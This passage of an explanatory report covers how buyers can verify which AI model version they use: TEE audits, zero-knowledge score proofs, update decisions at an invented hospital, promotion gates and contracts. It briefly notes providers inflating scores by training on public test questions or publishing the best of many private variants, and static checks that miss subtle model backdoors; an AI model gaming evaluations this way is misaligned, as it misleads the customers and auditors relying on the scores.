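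2. The provider and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh TEE. The provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads its encrypted questions and test code. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the hashes. It then publishes a single overall result in a transparency log, with a signed statement containing the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
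3. A third TEE, which will serve users, downloads these statements from the log. When the provider loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model's hash and the audit result.

The bank could keep the last statement for a dispute, like an AIR receipt with a test score attached.

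The published pseudocode has a gap that anyone who builds this should fix. In the second stage, the hardware signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, although the text treats the result as part of the statement. Somebody could therefore publish a different score next to a genuine signature. The third-stage check also compares only the model's hash, so it would still succeed if Larkfield added a system prompt that was absent from the audit. To detect that change, the bank would also have to compare the measurement of the serving software.

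### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tried the audit on Llama-3.1-8B, using Amazon's TEE. The TEE couldn't use a GPU and had little memory, so they quantized the model to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic replies.

| Set-up | Precision | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
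|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores | 4 bits | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores | 4 bits | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores | 4 bits | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no TEE | 16 bits | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The audit cost about 48 times as much per token as using the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 matches the cost comparison between the GPU and an ordinary processor. The protection itself added very little, since the TEE was only 10% slower than the same four cores without protection. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and some came from renting an eight-core machine and using only half of it. The team expects the overhead to fall to about five times with protected GPUs.

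The 51.4% score marks a reply wrong if the scoring program couldn't read it. Excluding those replies raises the score to 57.4%, so formatting may explain much of the gap to the GPU's 58.9%. The first three rows come from the same 4-bit model, but their scores differ by up to 4 points, which the team attributes to random word choice. A signed result can therefore identify exactly the right model and still report a score that is a few points off.

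### Does an audit of a quantized copy count for the original?

Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider audit the 4-bit copy and then serve the full model, because they consider the copy a valid approximation. But the signed statement from the first stage proves only that the copy came from the original, so testing is needed to show whether the two behave alike.

The comparison covered copies at 2, 4 and 8 bits. On readable answers, the 4-bit copy scored 56.2% and the 8-bit copy 57.5%. The 2-bit copy did worse mainly because it gave more unreadable answers. The three copies gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies to 500 prompts, but 12 in 500 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2% to 4.2%, so the true rates could still differ. Two versions can also give the same number of toxic replies, but to completely different prompts. In the main experiment, the 4-bit model's summaries scored 0.47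 for similarity to the reference summaries, against 0.58 at full precision, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

An audit of a quantized copy is decent evidence about how the full model handles common tasks, but weak evidence about its rare harmful answers. Many customers have the opposite problem, because their provider serves a quantized copy but advertises the full model's score. The safest policy is to audit the model at the precision customers get.

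### Tests on private weights in 2026

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outsiders tested a private Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret questions. The model ran on a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used reserve questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used only public material, with GPT-2 as the model.

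OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs code in the TEE only after both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code if the software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This didn't fully work in the pilot because Gemini's code relied on Google's own components. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect everything.

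Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash, and that Google's own service signs and verifies the attestation report. The design assumes that the cloud company won't collude with the chip maker against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so AVERI had to trust it more than if the model had run on another company's servers.

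The pilot helped evaluators with secret test questions more than it helped buyers, because Trask and colleagues report no scores or model hash. AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves, so the hardware's signature would not have covered a score. To give customers a result tied to one model version, Google would have to publish the model's hash and AVERI would have to sign a score that refers to it. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than computing power.

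Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that auditors need access to a model's internals to find hidden risks. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since proposed a system that would let auditors read or adjust a model's internal activity without copying its weights. Controls would limit what data leaves the trusted execution environment (TEE).

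The published measurements come from Tinfoil, which sells the platform that Pour Demain used. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 GPUs and used vllm-lens, an open-source tool, to copy out the model's internal activity. The protection slowed runs with vllm-lens by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. The paper's breakdown gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, so the 38% apparently comes from another model.

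Those percentages exclude the slowdown caused by the tool. In the detailed timings, the tool alone made a model 3.5 times slower, and the tool and the protection together made it 4.9 times slower than normal service. Usually, the main processor sends one instruction for each token, and the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations. The tool's code doesn't run during a replay, so the processor must send hundreds of separate instructions instead, and with protection switched on they all cross an encrypted link.

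This was a feasibility test. McCann-Sayles and Verma report no findings about GLM-5.1's safety and mention no developer that supplied secret weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar design and says the protected hardware is ready for production. The interface for inspecting models still needs to be built and validated, and a pilot facility is only a proposal.

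### Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark scores

A provider could also prove its score mathematically. South, Camuto and colleagues built a general system for this, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The provider runs the benchmark and produces a proof of inference for each question, with every proof tied to the same published hash of its weights. It can publish all the proofs, which exposes every answer, or combine them into one proof of the final score. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

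In 2024 this was practical only for tiny models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a key file of 219 GB. Each proof covered one token, so proving 500 multiple-choice answers would have taken about 16 days. Another system from that year, zkLLM, handled much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Proving the runs for 500 prompts one at a time would take about 54 hours, and checking the proofs would take about 20 minutes.

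Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU. It amounts to about 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token, whereas DeepProve needed 0.70 seconds for a model less than a hundredth of the size. If the rate holds for short texts, proving a benchmark of 500 prompts with 200 tokens each would take 26 to 40 minutes.

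Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit open-weight models on someone else's servers better than models with private weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. It proved answers from a 4-bit release of Llama 4 Maverick in a similar time, 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter in use.

Even a proof that takes little compute covers only what the provider chose to prove. In South and colleagues' basic design, the questions are public, so a provider could train on them and prove an inflated score. Checking a multiple-choice answer inside a proof is simple, but for a programming task the proof would also have to show that the generated code ran correctly.

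A proof also does not reveal tests that a provider ran but did not report. Trask and colleagues cite a leading lab that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the best one. An auditor could make such omissions harder by requiring the provider to log the model's hash and the chosen test before each run.

### When a bound result expires

A test result tied to a version's hash remains a true record of how that version scored, but a customer can't rely on it once it no longer describes the system they are using. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that proof of which version is running would show whether earlier evaluation results still apply. However, there seems to be no agreed rule for which changes mean a result no longer applies.

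Under the strictest rule, a test result would expire whenever any hash changed, so the bank would need a new audit after every bug fix. Tying the result only to a hash of the weights would be too lenient, because the result would remain valid even if the system prompt changed.

Listing each part of the served configuration separately would be better. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's protected inference service already publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A test result could list the same items, along with the filters, sampling settings and precision. The bank could then see what had changed and repeat only the tests that the change might affect.

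| Change | Hash of the weights | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, merging or a new checkpoint | Changes | Everything about how the model answers |
| New adapter | Stays the same for the base model | Everything, with the adapter loaded |
| Different precision | Changes | All safety tests; for routine tasks, a side-by-side comparison may be enough |
| System prompt | Stays the same | Every test of the finished product |
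| Filters | Stays the same | Harmful requests, harmless ones that the filter might block, and any other model that answers flagged requests |
| Sampling or reasoning settings | Stays the same | The customer's main tasks, and safety tests that depend on rare answers |
| Serving software or hardware | Stays the same | A fixed set of prompts, then the full tests if the answers differ by more than chance |

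Changes to the system prompt need such broad testing because small edits can have wide effects, as Anthropic found with its instruction to keep answers short. The last row is a compromise between cost and safety. A short comparison would probably reveal a fault like the one in GPT-6's image handling, but only if the fixed prompts included images.

Customers can apply these rules only to parts that the attestation covers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 issues, and its first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement. A change to such data could invalidate the bank's test results without any visible sign.

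Results can also become less relevant while the model stays the same, for example if the bank starts using Tern for mortgage advice after an audit that covered only complaints. Because new attacks keep appearing, the auditor can put an expiry date on any claim about resistance to attacks.

The hardware behind the signature may fail too. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' TEEs, so that customers can still rely on one if another turns out to be broken. But every extra TEE holds a copy of the weights and the questions, so breaking any one TEE could expose both.

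## Deciding whether to accept an update

Few buyers can run every check on every update, so they need an order for the checks and a rule for when to stop. In this invented example, Ashdene, a group of hospitals, uses a language model called Wren to summarise patients' notes for doctors. Wren comes from Larkfield, which also sells Tern. On 1 June, Larkfield announces that version 3.2 of Wren will replace version 3.1 on 1 September.

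Ashdene writes down its decision rule before looking at the new version, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results:

1. Refuse the update if any evidence contradicts Larkfield's claims, or if the hospital's own test finds a serious new fault.
2. Allow limited use if some evidence is missing but nothing contradicts the claims, and set a date by which the evidence must arrive.
3. Accept the update if the required evidence is complete and the hospital's own test finds no serious fault.

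A missing signature or log entry is grounds for refusal, not for limited use.

### With open weights on the hospital's own servers

Suppose first that Larkfield publishes Wren's weights as a 140 GB download. Ashdene runs the quickest checks first, so that catching a bad file takes minutes of machine time instead of weeks of staff time. The staff times below are guesses for this example.

| Check | Input | Rough time | Pass condition | If it fails |
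|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer's identity | Signature bundle; signer's name from the contract | Under a second | Valid signature from the expected signer | Delete the files and phone Larkfield |
| Hash | Downloaded files and signed manifest | 7–20 minutes | Every file is in the manifest and matches it | Download again once, then report it |
| Position in the log | Receipt, saved root, search for newer records | Seconds | The log is consistent, and no later record withdraws 3.2 | Don't install; ask Larkfield and an auditor |
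| Transition record | Signed record linking 3.1 to 3.2 | 1 hour | The parent's hash is that of the version Ashdene runs | Ask for the missing records, or treat 3.2 as a new model |
| Training record | Record whose hash is in the transition record | Half a day | The hash matches and the data sources are acceptable | Refuse if the hash differs; limited use if the record is missing |
| Certificate | Proof, checker and premises | Minutes to run, 2 hours to read | The proof is valid for 3.2 and the premises are true | Test the property instead |
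| Bound test results | Signed scores | 1 hour | They give 3.2's hash and Ashdene's settings | Ignore the scores |
| Serving attestation | Startup record from Ashdene's own server | 7 minutes or more per start | The server loaded the approved files | The server refuses to start |

The certificate in this case covers only a small conventional program that copies the allergy list from the patient's record into every summary. Nobody can yet prove that a language model's summary includes everything important.

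Ashdene therefore needs its own regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same past cases. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models generally scored higher, but with so much variation that the paper advises hospitals not to treat a recent release date as a sign of better clinical performance.

Another language model could compare each summary with the notes, but it may miss many omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on a related task, checking notes that AI tools draft from consultations. Each judge scored a correct note and a flawed copy separately. The judges gave the flawed copy a lower score 79–94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would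 give 50%. Results improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes.

Ashdene's clinicians do the same thing by hand. They take 300 past records and list ten facts in each that a doctor would need. At ten minutes a record this takes 50 hours, but the hospital can reuse the list for later updates. Checking one version's summaries for all 3,000 facts takes about eight hours at ten seconds a fact. The clinicians work from the original records because existing summaries may contain errors. Fox and colleagues found at least one material discrepancy in each of the 98 clinician-written notes they compared with transcripts.

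Version 3.2 passes all of these checks, so Ashdene accepts it and deploys it on one ward first. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) recommends limited initial deployments and monitoring with actions agreed in advance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which concerns AI in lending, lists what a governed change should have: a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path. Larkfield's transition record gives the cause and Larkfield's approver. Ashdene supplies its own test and approver, and keeps the files for 3.1 so that it can roll back.

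### Through an API

Suppose Larkfield keeps the weights private and Ashdene sends its notes to Larkfield's servers. The hospital can still check the signature on the transition record and the record's position in the log. Those two checks take the same few seconds, and the response to a failure is the same, but the other six checks change.

| Check | Input | Rough time | Pass condition | If it fails |
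|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Hashes in Larkfield's notice and records; no files | Minutes | All of them give the same hash for 3.2 | Ask which version Larkfield will serve |
| Transition record | The signed record, including prompt and filters | 2 hours | The parent is the configuration Ashdene uses now | Treat 3.2 as a new product |
| Training record | An auditor's signed report | 2–6 weeks | The auditor matched the record to its hash and found the data acceptable | Refuse if the auditor finds a contradiction; otherwise limited use |
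| Certificate | The allergy program, run by Ashdene | Minutes | The proof is valid for the program Ashdene runs | Test the property instead |
| Bound test results | Signed scores | 1 hour | Same hash, prompt, filters and precision as the service | Ignore the scores |
| Serving attestation | Hardware report from Larkfield's server | Seconds per connection, after days of setup | Genuine chip, approved software and the expected weights | Send no patient data |

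In this version of the case, the regression test finds no serious fault, but the auditor's report won't be ready until mid-July and Larkfield won't offer attestation until the end of July. Ashdene lets one outpatient clinic use 3.2 if its doctors read each summary alongside the full notes. Nobody may use it for discharge letters, and everyone else stays on 3.1. If the evidence hasn't arrived by 1 August, Ashdene will refuse the update, leaving itself a month to make other arrangements before 3.1 becomes unavailable.

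As a stopgap until Larkfield offers attestation, the hospital sends the same prompts to the service every day and compares the answers statistically. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* argues for this kind of routine, likening it to the control samples that medical laboratories run.

Many providers offer no attestation. A hospital that accepts only attested updates may be left without a supplier, so it should decide in advance which evidence it requires and which it prefers.

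### An update with valid records and a dangerous fault

In October, Larkfield releases version 3.3. Every signature, hash and log entry is valid. The transition record accurately describes the change as fine-tuning on shorter summaries, and 3.3 scores higher than 3.2 on an auditor's signed test.

Ashdene's regression test also shows an overall improvement. Version 3.2 included 2,880 of the 3,000 facts, and 3.3 includes 2,910. But 3.3 leaves out 45 facts that 3.2 included, and 30 of those say that a doctor had recently stopped the patient's blood thinner. Someone who reads only the summary might think the patient still takes it, so Ashdene refuses the update.

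Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such losses negative flips. The rate here is 45 ÷ 2,880, or about 1.6%. Sheng and Lu studied five updates that raised the average accuracy of small open-weight models by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 problems that its predecessor had solved. A higher average score is therefore poor evidence that an update is safe for a particular use.

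By refusing 3.3, Ashdene gives up the 75 facts that only 3.3 included. If it had already adopted 3.3, going back would have lost more facts than the update did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same pattern in models that judge search results, where reverting a successful upgrade could cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade did. Ashdene still refuses 3.3 because of how much harm the 30 omissions could do.

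A compromise would be to use 3.3 for most patients and 3.2 for anyone with a blood thinner in their records. Sheng and Lu tried something similar by sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of the three examples they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Ashdene's rule might do better because it targets patients already known to be affected, but the hospital would have to test the combination and keep both versions running.

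### Automated admission gates

Software can handle the early checks. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", a program that examines models, adapters, datasets and software packages before they enter a trusted system. The gate looks for evidence for each claim about a file and applies the organization's policy.

A signature tied to the files' hashes supports the claim that Larkfield released them, and the policy lists the signers that Ashdene accepts. The claim that Larkfield trained the model on particular data needs a signed statement with hashes of the data, code and resulting model. The gate tests the claim that the files are safe to load by checking their format and scanning them for malware, and the policy can ban formats that run code when opened. The publisher also declares which permissions the model needs, such as internet access,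 and the gate can restrict the model to those.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the file, and records the reasons. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what would resolve the problem, such as a signature or a safer format. An organization with a sandbox can also load the model there and may block it if it tries to contact an outside server. Quarantine is stricter than Ashdene's limited use, because no patient's notes go through a quarantined model.

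The paper contains no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on compromised software packages, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors, and to measure delays, false alarms and coverage, which they define as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on coverage, so a buyer should read any future coverage figure together with the false alarms. They also acknowledge that static checks can't fully detect subtle backdoors. The gate would have admitted Wren 3.3 too, unless Ashdene's policy also required it to pass the regression test.

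### A lockfile for the whole system

Wren is only one part of what Ashdene's doctors use. A lockfile, long standard in ordinary software, lists the exact version of every component so that an operator can rebuild the same system later. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems need one that also states which components depend on each other. Ashdene's might look like this:

| Component | Pinned by | Must match |
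|---|---|---|
| Wren 3.2 | Manifest hash | The approved transition record |
| Adapter for the hospital's abbreviations | File hash | The exact version of Wren it was trained on |
| Prompt | Text hash | The format of Wren's answers |
| Index of treatment guidelines | Snapshot hash | The embedding model that built it |
| Embedding model | File hash | The index |
| Filters | Hash of the rules | Wren's usual answers and refusals |

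The third column prevents faults that cause no error message. The system uses the embedding model to find relevant guidelines. If Ashdene replaces that model but keeps the old index, searches still return documents, but less relevant ones. A program that reads the lockfile can exit at startup until someone rebuilds the index. Ashdene should also store the lockfile's hash with every summary, so that if a doctor reports an error, the hospital can find other summaries from the same configuration.

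Working lockfiles exist for some parts of AI systems. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes one for skills, the add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. Its tool produced identical lockfiles when run twice on each of ten test configurations. This shows that the lockfile is reproducible, but not that an agent will behave the same way each time.

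With open weights, Ashdene can keep a copy of every file in the list and restore the system at any time. Through an API, it can pin only a model name, which stops working when Larkfield withdraws the version. The lockfile then describes a system the hospital can't rebuild. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that enforcing a pin requires either a local copy or a neutral registry that can't rewrite its history, and customers of a private model usually have neither.

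An API customer may not even control the model's settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature or two other sampling settings, so a lockfile can't pin them. The best the customer can do is keep evidence of how the old version behaved. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends saving the version name, the dates of use, any changes the vendor announced, and representative outputs.

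### Contract terms

A contract can require a provider to do things that a lockfile can't enforce. Providers' published policies are a useful starting point for negotiation, but they cover only model retirement.

| Provider | Minimum notice of retirement | Conditions to watch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
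| Anthropic | 60 days | Amazon and Google set their own dates on some platforms |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models | No extensions; emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 idle days |

These policies can change. In 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for most models, three times the current minimum. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six. In a thread title on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice". A hospital should therefore put the notice periods it needs into its contract.

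The contract should require notice of changes to the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights, with a signed transition record for each change. It should let the provider make urgent security fixes first and explain them within, say, a day. The hospital should also control automatic upgrades. Microsoft's *model retirements* describes how the company's standard service replaced two versions of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 when those versions retired on 31 March 2026. Customers can turn such upgrades off, but their service then stops on the retirement date. For patient notes, losing the service is probably safer than using an untested model, if doctors can work without it.

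**Overlap between versions.** Ashdene needs access to both versions while it runs its regression test, waits for an auditor and gives Larkfield time to fix any fault. The audit takes six weeks and repairs take four, so 60 days is too short. Ashdene should ask for at least 90 days and preferably 180. Under AWS's rule about idle customers, a hospital that keeps an old version only as a backup could lose access to it. The contract should exempt backups, or the hospital should send the old version a few test prompts every week.

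**Access to records.** Ashdene should have a right to the transition records and signed test results, and its auditor should have a right to the training record. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* summarises guidance for American hospitals. The guidance lists vendor updates as one cause of changes in performance. It advises hospitals to ask for validation evidence when they buy a tool and, where possible, to get the vendor's help testing it on representative local data. Legal duties to document models rarely give a customer this much access.

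If Ashdene refuses an update, it should be able to end the contract without a penalty and take its prompts, logs and fine-tuning data with it. It can also negotiate continued use of the old version. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between customers and model providers. Larkfield could also deposit the weights with a third party, who would run them for Ashdene if Larkfield withdrew the version early.

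If Larkfield breaks these terms, a court may award Ashdene compensation months later, but the doctors need summaries the next morning. The hospital should therefore practise working from the full notes and keep a second model that has already passed its regression test.
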